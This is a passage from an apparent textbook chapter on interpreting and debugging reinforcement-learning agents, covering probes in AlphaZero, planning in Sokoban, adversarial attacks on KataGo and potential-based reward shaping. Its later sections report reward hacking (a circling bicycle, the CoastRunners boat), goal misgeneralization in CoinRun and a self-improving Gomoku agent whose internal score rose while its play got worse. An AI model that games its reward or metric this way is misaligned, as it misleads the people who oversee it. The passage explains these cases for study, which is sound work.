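The researchers found these features only when the agent had trained on many different levels. They proposed that a network tends to develop interpretable features for the aspects of a game that vary enough during training. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and they found interpretable features for objects. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules of movement, and the features for these were much harder to interpret.

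They tested the idea by training two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers independently judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The averages of their four ratings show a clear rise, and so does the agents' success on new levels:

| Number of training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
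| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them. One such agent's critic seemed to use irrelevant background objects to track how many steps remained. An agent that constantly faces new levels has to recognise coins and enemies wherever they appear, and people already have words for those features.

The ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable, while the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear to them. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, varied training levels would help the agent and also make it easier for people to understand.

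### When chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

In the CoinRun study, the researchers found features and then named them. With a probe, like those OpenAI trained on its Dota agent, researchers start with a concept and test whether they can predict it from the network's activity. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to find out when AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing itself, came to represent ideas that human players use. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible moves, and they studied only the network.

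For a concept with a numerical value, such as how freely a side's pieces can move, their probe has the form

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 numbers that make up one layer's activity, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For a concept that is either present or absent, such as a threat of checkmate, the probe converts the same sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that the probe's output matches the concept on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions, and a penalty on large weights keeps the probe simple. A more complicated probe might work out the concept by itself from the positions of the pieces, so its success would be weak evidence that AlphaZero represents the concept.

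Even a simple probe needs controls. McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, because if that works just as well, the network has not made the concept any easier to read. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, since a probe that could do this could fit almost anything. They then measured accuracy on positions the probe had not seen, using

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

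An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe is no better than guessing the average. Many concepts passed these tests. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on the tenth of the network's 20 layers predicted the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, with an r² above 0.75. Other concepts, including some about pawns, were hard to predict at any stage of training.

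The researchers also estimated how much various concepts affected AlphaZero's own evaluation of a position, and recorded which opening moves it preferred. Training lasted a million steps, but much of the basic knowledge appeared in the first tenth:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| About 16,000 | The evaluation began to depend on material, the value of the pieces each side has |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves quickly replaced nearly random ones |
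| About 32,000 | Many concepts became easier to predict, and king safety, threats and mobility began to affect the evaluation |
| About 128,000 | The values of the pieces settled close to those in chess books |

Before seeing any of these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He received 100 games from each pairing. He noticed that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly, while the version from 32,000 steps evaluated it well. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account fits the measurements of the network's internals well.

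Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. To test this, the researchers had versions from different points in training play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123 points. These results give the remark little support, because we would expect the later gain to be larger in the positional openings if positional skill had been catching up.

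McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe for "the queen can be captured" may be detecting something that usually accompanies it. Changing the position on the board doesn't always separate the two. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving it out of danger would put the king in check. Probes can also detect only concepts that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), however, describes a search for new concepts, which four grandmasters then studied.

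### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went beyond correlation by editing the representations their probes had found. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game with which to try out moves in advance. The researchers wanted to know whether it had nevertheless learned to plan, meaning to form sequences of future actions, evaluate their consequences and act on the result.

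The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates these numbers three times before each move. For every square, the researchers used probes to try to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. They also tried to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for its own square, yet it did far better than probes given the game's raw observation.

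The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they led to a dead end. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate over those steps. The agent also solved more levels with this extra time, and its ability to benefit from the wait developed at about the same stage of training as the readable routes.

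A probe for a direction, or for "never", has a list of weights w_k. To edit the plan, the researchers added those weights to the network's activity g at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the average success rate over 200 levels of each type, with random weights of similar size for comparison:

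| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, though their results varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the network near the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. But the probes' weights worked much better, especially in the third layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the routes the probes reveal. The researchers also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

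### How the Sokoban network builds its routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network's activity consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square. The researchers inspected all the channels and identified 59 that represent future movement. In a channel for pushing right, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the other channels.

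When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. To rule out the number of channels as the explanation, they erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

They then tried to change the agent's next action by editing the channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the channels for boxes and 53.2% with those for the agent's own movement. With probes, the rates were 82.5% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, though the difference for boxes is small. The low figure for the agent's movement is hard to compare with the high success rates of Bush and colleagues, who edited routes over whole games rather than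 single actions.

The network's weights show how it extends a route. Activity on one square spreads to the next square in the same direction, or more weakly round a corner. It spreads forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases it. If two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in one level, both routes stayed active. After they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

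According to the researchers, the agent's path channels do not represent the length of a route at all. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one connects the box to the target sooner. An observer might think that the agent compares lengths, since it also loses 0.1 of reward with each step. The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent choose a longer route, which such an observer would not have expected.

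They found the same mechanisms in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. The results are now established enough that *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes them among its criteria for judging whether AI agents can make such discoveries themselves.

### When a network looks ahead but plays something else

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports a related ability in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero. The researchers ran the program's network on puzzles whose solutions take several moves and on a slightly altered version of each, then copied the activity for one square from the altered version into the original. This had little effect for most squares, but for the square where the player's second move would land, it reduced the network's preference for the correct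 first move by an unusually large amount. The network's choice of first move therefore depended on information about a later one.

The experiment requires altered positions that differ from the original in a controlled way. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains that Leela normally receives earlier positions as well as the current one, so the researchers used a version that takes only the current board as input and plays equally well.

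But a network's look-ahead does not always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that a chess network gets wrong and reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override a look-ahead mechanism that is still working. On these puzzles, someone who assumed that the mechanism determined the move would have predicted the wrong one.

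## Finding out which skills an agent lacks

A chess network can miss a winning move even though its ability to look ahead is intact, so a developer can't tell from the failure alone what to change. The developer first has to find out in which situations the agent fails, which skill it lacks there, and why it didn't learn that skill.

### What a 90% win rate can hide

Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games. In 5% of them, the opponent slips past the front line and attacks the agent's base from behind, and the agent loses every time. If w is its win rate in all other games, then

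0.95w + 0.05 × 0 = 0.90

so w is about 0.947. Another agent might win 90% of its games with or without such an attack. The two have the same average, but the first could gain almost five percentage points by learning one skill, while the second needs to improve in general.

Separate win rates for each situation reveal the difference after relatively few games. In 100 games, the first agent would face about five attacks from behind and lose all five. The second would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of losing all five. This calculation assumes that the observer chose the situation before counting. An observer who instead searches ten lost games for a common feature will usually find one, and then has to check it against new games.

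The average win rate also depends on the opponents. If the attack occurs in only one game in 1,000, it lowers that average by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 replays contain no example of it. But an opponent who knows about the weakness may be able to exploit it in every game, which could bring the agent's win rate against that opponent close to zero.

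### From a failure to its cause

The first step is to sort the failures by situation. An observer should also count attempts and successes, because an agent never fails at something it never attempts. In 2,000 test games of Frogger, the best of Sequeira and Gervasio's agents lost 2,395 of its 3,460 lives in the river, while the agent that avoided the river lost none there.

The next step is to build a test scene that isolates the suspected skill. For the attack from behind, each test could start with enemy units already behind the base and no fighting elsewhere. The observer would vary the number of attackers and run the same tests with the attackers in front of the base. If the agent fails both versions, it probably can't defend its base at all. If it fails only when attacked from behind, the direction matters. If it passes both, it has the skill, and something earlier in the full game must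 prevent the agent from using it.

Once the scene reproduces the failure, the observer can look for the cause. Five causes are common, and each has its own test:

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never tried the behaviour | The behaviour does not appear in records of training | Start some training games just before the rewarded result and see whether the agent learns to reach it |
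| The reward does not favour the behaviour | The agent tried it in training but did not do it more often | Calculate the return with and without the behaviour |
| The agent does not perceive what the behaviour depends on | It acts the same whether or not the crucial fact is true | Change only that fact and compare the agent's observations, then its action probabilities |
| The agent lacks the necessary action | No version of the agent has ever produced the result | Have a person or a simple program attempt it with only the agent's actions |
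| The agent learned to avoid the behaviour | It tried early in training and then stopped | Remove the danger, make sure the agent can observe this, and see whether it still stays away |

Checking the agent's actions and observations first makes sense because it requires no further training. OpenAI's Dota agent ignored Roshan because early attempts had ended badly. It also walked into dangerous areas, but this was because its observations did not include them, so more practice with the same observations could not have fully solved the problem.

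An agent can also lack a skill for several reasons at once. For the Frogger agent that avoided the river, the penalty for dying there was twice the reward for reaching the far side. Sequeira and Gervasio also set its initial estimates of the return to zero, while the other agents started with optimistic estimates of 5,000, which encourage exploration. If a developer removed only the penalty, the agent might still explore too little to find the reward.

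The overcautious agent, which lost 3,027 of its 4,326 lives to the time limit, had a problem with perception. Its observations showed whether there was a car in each direction but not how far away it was. Its long range of vision made these observations less useful, because distant cars looked the same as near ones.

### Reviewing a lost StarCraft II game

An agent may lose a long game because of a decision it made well before it was visibly in trouble. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues adapted after-action review, a method the US Army developed in the 1970s. The reviewer asks what was supposed to happen, what happened and why, first about the whole game, then about single decisions, and finally about the agent's predictions. The researchers designed the process for people who know the game but not the algorithms behind the agent.

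Their example is a custom game built with StarCraft II, in which two AI players fight along two lanes. Every 30 seconds, each player can buy buildings that produce troops for a lane, or invest in future income. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's two main buildings. If neither player has done so after 40 decisions, the player who owns the main building with the least health loses.

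The agent evaluates possible purchases by predicting two steps ahead. One network quickly discards unpromising actions, another predicts the next state of the game, and a third estimates the probability of winning from that state. The software displays these predictions as a tree, so a reviewer can compare them with what happened.

Tabatabai and colleagues describe how an invented user, Jane, would investigate a game that their agent lost. She starts with charts of the whole game, where she sees that the health of the agent's bottom building begins to fall sharply at decision 13 and that the enemy began to gain an advantage in that lane at about decision 11. At that point, the agent had predicted that the enemy would buy a single Immortal, a strong and expensive unit, but the enemy bought nine Marines.

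Before watching the next decision, Jane writes down that the agent should buy something for the bottom lane. The agent instead buys troops for the top lane. The tree shows that the agent gave most of its options, in both lanes, a 98% to 99% chance of winning. Jane concludes that the agent had noticed the threat but underestimated its urgency, and suggests more training in situations where the agent is strong in one lane and slightly behind in the other.

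Her conclusion is reasonable, but she cannot confirm it from the review, because the agent might have lost the bottom lane whatever it bought. To find out, a developer could restart the game at decision 12, make the agent buy troops that are effective against Marines, and repeat this many times. If the agent still usually lost, the mistake came earlier.

Jane also finds a possible fault in the predictions. At decision 13, the agent's two highest-rated purchases differ by one Marine, the weakest unit in the game, yet it gives one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%. She blames the network that predicts the next state, but if the two predicted states are almost identical, the fault is probably in the network that estimates the probability of winning.

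This account shows how a review would work, but no user study has yet tested whether the new tool helps. Tabatabai and colleagues report that people in earlier studies understood agents better and found more bugs when they used after-action review. In those studies, however, the researchers had selected the decisions because they knew something was wrong with them, and choosing among all the decisions in a game is harder.

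### Measuring where an agent is unsure

Software can help choose the moments worth reviewing. Sequeira and Gervasio's software records how often an agent visits each situation, because the agent may not have explored rare situations enough. It also identifies situations in which the agent's actions vary widely, which may mean the agent hasn't learned what to do there.

Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to neural networks. They define an agent's confidence at time t as

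C(t) = 1 − 2J, where J = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln n

Here p_i is the probability the policy assigns to action i, and n is the number of actions. If all actions are equally likely, J is 1 and confidence is −1. If one of four actions has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, J is about 0.12 and confidence is about 0.76.

Other measures use the critic's estimate of future reward. One tracks how quickly this estimate rises or falls. Another measures surprise by comparing the previous estimate with the reward that followed plus the discounted new estimate. A large difference may indicate a situation unlike those in training.

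The researchers tested these measures on an agent that plays small StarCraft II battles in which it has to destroy a command centre. It succeeded in 36% of 1,000 games, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. They then grouped the games using only these measures, and watched what the agent did in each group. The table leaves out a group with only three games, and the critic's estimates run from −1 to 1:

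| What the agent typically did | Mean confidence | Critic's mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Captured a Starport, gained aircraft and destroyed the command centre | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Attacked an undefended command centre with Marines, or lost them attacking another building | 0.31 | −0.39 |
| Attacked with Marauders, another kind of infantry, and failed | 0.03 | −0.48 |
| Gained siege tanks, which then wandered around (three groups) | −0.37 to −0.25 | −0.71 to −0.65 |

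The agent uses aircraft well but seems not to have learned how to use tanks, which the overall success rate of 36% would not have revealed. A test scene could place tanks in front of a weakly defended command centre. If the agent destroys the centre, the tanks may have wandered because the agent has trouble finding the target or getting them past obstacles.

The software can also suggest why an agent's confidence changed. The researchers trained a second model to predict each measure from 529 features of the game, then calculated how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In one replay, the agent's confidence in using its aircraft dropped suddenly at about step 85. The aircraft had turned away from the command centre as the ground units got into a fight. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn to keep its ground units out of such fights when it has aircraft, but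 they did not retrain it to see whether this would help.

Low confidence is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that an agent lacks a skill. An agent that reaches a fork with two equally good routes may choose each half the time. High confidence does not prove skill either, because an agent can strongly prefer a bad move. Confidence measures work best for finding problems that make an agent uncertain.

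### Checking positions, games and versions in Gomoku

A developer who tries to add a missing skill also has to check that the agent has gained it. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Gomoku, where players take turns placing stones on a 15-by-15 board and the first to get five in a row wins. Each agent is a language model with a harness, the software that gives it observations, memory and tools. The agents try to improve by writing notes, small programs or a complete playing strategy, not by reinforcement learning, and the model itself stays the same. The paper's checks could still be used on any agent whose games and earlier versions are available.

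The researchers first tested the agents on 1,876 fixed positions. A separate program listed the moves that would accomplish the most important task in each, such as completing five in a row or blocking the opponent. The share of positions where the agent chooses such a move is its pass rate, which depends on two things:

P(pass) = P(legal) × P(pass | legal)

One agent, Reflexion, writes notes about its past games. Without notes, 49.8% of its moves on the larger set of 1,756 positions were legal, and 16.0% of those legal moves passed, for an overall pass rate of 8.0%. With one set of notes, 83.5% of its moves were legal but only 12.3% of those passed, for an overall pass rate of 10.3%. The agent had learned to avoid occupied squares but showed no sign of having learned to choose better moves.

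Another possible explanation is that the newly legal moves came in harder positions, which would lower the average even if the agent played no worse elsewhere. To check this, Ban and colleagues looked only at positions where the agent made a legal move both with and without notes. The agent passed 19 fewer of these positions with the notes than without them. None of the six sets of notes improved the pass rate among legal moves on either set of positions.

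Testing on whole games revealed a different failure in Voyager, which writes small programs and a script that controls when they run. After learning, it created a row of four with both ends open in all 20 test games, up from none before. Such a row normally wins on the next turn, but Voyager never completed it and lost every game. Each time, its opponent could also complete five in a row, at either of two squares. Voyager's script checked for threats before checking for a win, so it blocked one square and the opponent played the other.

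Voyager had a component that correctly put winning first, but the script never reached it. Tests of that component alone would have missed the fault. However, the 20 games followed only four sequences of moves, so they provide less evidence than 20 varied games would.

The third agent, DGM, rewrites the code of its own strategy. The researchers compared successive versions on the 1,756 positions and in 20 games against their strongest test program:

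| Version | Positions passed | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Initial strategy | 48.7% | 20 |
| OB-3 | 70.5% | 19 |
| OB-5 | 64.6% | 9 |
| OB-6 | 63.0% | 0 |
| OB-7 | 63.0% | 0 |

OB-5 failed 103 positions that OB-3 had passed, and passed none that OB-3 had failed. OB-6 failed another 29 and again passed no new ones. OB-7 chose a different move from OB-6 in only one of 7,234 positions. Yet the score that guided DGM's own development rose from 150.4 for its first revised version to 312.6 for OB-7. Anyone who followed only that score would have thought the agent was still improving.

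The table also shows a weakness of testing on fixed positions. OB-6 passed many more of them than the initial strategy, yet it lost all 20 games while the initial strategy won them all. A pass rate gives every position the same weight, but a single position that comes up in every game can decide every result. Developers therefore need to test agents on full games as well as fixed positions. In Gomoku, a program can identify good moves from the rules, which is much harder in a game like Dota.

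### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Sorting an agent's failures doesn't help if it hardly ever fails. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, and it learned to complete them reliably. They saw it run past the coin only when they moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level.

Call the intended goal, touching the coin, R, and the rival goal, reaching the right-hand end, R′. In training, an agent that achieved one also achieved the other, so for practical purposes

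R(τ) = R′(τ) for every training game τ

The reward therefore did not favor agents that pursued the coin. To expose the fault, an observer has to list what stayed the same throughout training and then change it.

Such a test also needs a baseline. The one in *CoinRun* was a program that kept moving right, and its success rate was within four percentage points of the trained agent's. Langosco and colleagues instead used the rate at which an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent touched the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have slightly influenced its path.

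To distinguish this fault from a lack of skill, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin. To investigate the cause, they trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. The original agent's network could therefore have learned to find coins, but its training had not required it to. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports an independent replication of the original fault.

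Features other than position can also mislead an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It had apparently learned to follow colour rather than shape. The reward had never distinguished the two, so whether this counts as a fault depends on what the designer wanted.

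Software may be able to propose such rival goals. An algorithm called ACE used 50 new CoinRun levels, without receiving any reward, to produce two hypotheses, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person could then see an example of each and choose the right one. After a person chose and the agent trained further, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. The company that developed ACE keeps the algorithm proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

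### Training an opponent to find a weakness

Moving the coin worked because researchers suspected that its position mattered. When researchers have no particular weakness in mind, they can use another agent to search for one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. The attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When considering a move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. Against a strong version of KataGo, it would at first have lost almost every game and had little to learn from, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

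A game of Go ends when both players pass, one after the other. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules that KataGo was using. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures them. KataGo's confidence would have given no warning, because it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a losing game and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture.

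More search helped KataGo only partly. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

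Amateurs could beat the attacker, although it beat KataGo, a program that can beat professionals. A ranking based on average results would place KataGo far above both the amateurs and the attacker, so it would not predict the attacker's wins against KataGo.

People could also learn the weakness from the attacker's games. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied them and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since beaten several Go programs the same way. The attacker's own version of the strategy was less general, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

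The weakness persisted in part because self-play rarely produced the positions that would have exposed it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker began to win again with a slightly different form of the same attack.

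The developers added positions from two more attackers in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that yet another attacker still beat the version from May 2024, by getting it to form a larger, more oblong ring. The main results were:

| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First to use the ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
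| May 2023 | The same | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | The same, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | The same, after more training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| May 2024 | A new one | 65,536 | 56% |

The May 2023 version had learned to resist the original attacker but still did not judge such rings reliably. A developer who tested it only against that attacker would have thought the repair was complete. A better test is to train a new attacker against each repaired version and record how much computation the training needs. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against the repaired program than against the original, so the repair had helped. They think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical.

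## Changing the reward

KataGo's developers tried to remove its weakness by changing the positions it trained on. Developers can also change the reward. This may take only a line of code, but it can affect everything the agent does, including things it already did well.

### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

In a simple example, a corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right. The only reward is 2 for reaching cell 3, which ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 0.9² × 2 = 1.62.

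Q-learning, a standard training method, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each cell. After every step, it moves the estimate for that step towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next cell. If all the estimates start at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the last step, from cell 2 to cell 3. If the agent walks straight there again, the estimate for the step from cell 1 to cell 2 rises, because the best action in cell 2 now has a positive estimate. The estimate for the first step rises only on the third success. Many algorithms pass rewards back over more steps at a time, but a game of Dota has thousands of steps.

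Intermediate rewards give the agent useful feedback sooner, which is why OpenAI rewarded its Dota agent for gold and towers as well as for winning. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal. The first step to the right now pays immediately, and walking straight to the goal returns

1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 2) = 4.33

But the agent can also step from cell 0 to cell 1, step back, and repeat this forever. It then collects the bonus on every second step:

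1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Pacing is worth more than finishing, so an agent that maximises this reward will never reach the goal.

A smaller bonus would avoid the problem in this corridor. An agent in cell 2 that finishes gets b + 2, where b is the bonus. If it steps back and paces between cells 1 and 2, it gets 0.9b / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b. Finishing is better when b is below about 0.53. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, pacing is worth about 49.7b and the limit drops to about 0.04. A designer who chose a bonus of 0.5 and later raised the discount factor to make the agent look further ahead would end up with an agent that paces.

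### Added rewards that cancel out

The bonus goes wrong because it pays for each step towards the goal, while a step back costs nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form an added reward must take to avoid such faults. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

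F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so it cancels. If the game never ends, γ^N shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

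Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, proves the same result for single actions. If Q(s, a) is the return from action a in state s under the original reward, the return under the shaped reward is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. This holds whichever policy the agent follows afterwards, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

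In the corridor, the designer could set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, which makes it −3, −2, −1 and 0 in the four cells. The three steps to the right then earn extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1, while stepping back from cell 1 to cell 0 costs 0.7. These are the returns from cell 0:

| Added reward | Walking straight to the goal | Pacing between cells 0 and 1 forever |
|---|---|---|
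| None | 1.62 | 0 |
| 1 for every step towards the goal | 4.33 | 5.26 |
| Potential of minus the distance | 4.62 | 3.00 |

With the potential, both returns are 3 higher than with no added reward, because Φ(s₀) is −3. Finishing keeps its lead of 1.62.

When a game ends, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains, and it may differ between endings. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states, each one step away. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

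The remedy is to set the potential to zero whenever a game ends, including when time runs out, as it does after 100 steps in the key-and-door game. If the agent is next to the door at that moment, the potential there must be zero, although the same square keeps its usual potential in games that continue.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make the wrong policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the game. For example, a designer who knows that the game is this corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, can safely add the bonus of 0.5. The bonus is not based on a potential, but finishing is still the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

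The choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. As Klassen points out, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, these values are 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for the first three cells, and 0 for the last. Every step to the right then has a total reward of exactly 0, and stepping back from cell 1 has a total reward of about −0.34, so the agent can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate may help. In one of the paper's test games, a move on a grid goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The estimated value of each state was minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

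Potentials can also reward subgoals. In the key-and-door game, the potential could rise when the agent picks up the key and fall when it drops the key, so picking it up repeatedly would gain nothing. A poor potential can still slow training. If the potential were minus the distance to the exit, the agent would lose reward whenever it walked away from the door to fetch the key. Fetching the key would remain the best policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

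### A circling bicycle and a circling boat

An agent learning to ride a bicycle found the same loophole as in the corridor example. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted the agent to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the other half. A potential based on distance to the goal would have penalised it for riding away.

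Repeatable rewards cause problems in other tasks too. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring. If it can reach the ball often enough, those rewards may add up to more than the reward for a goal.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent collects high reward in a way its designer did not intend. The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, the company had included the game in an internal benchmark and assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

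The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players, so anyone who looked only at the score would have thought it was the better racer.

Potential-based shaping would not have helped OpenAI's boat agent, although DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as an example of shaping that is not based on a potential. The agent's original reward was the game's own score, which it could raise without finishing the race. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy earns the most reward, so if circling in the lagoon earns the most, it will still do so after a designer adds a potential for progress along the course. The designer has to correct the original reward first, for example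 by rewarding the agent for finishing the race. Clark and Amodei suggest demonstrations or human feedback as other ways to convey what the agent should do.

Making the final reward much larger than the others reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes agents for Pokémon battles, in which two players' creatures fight in turns. The reward was

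R = r_hp + ½ r_stat + r_faint + 100 r_win

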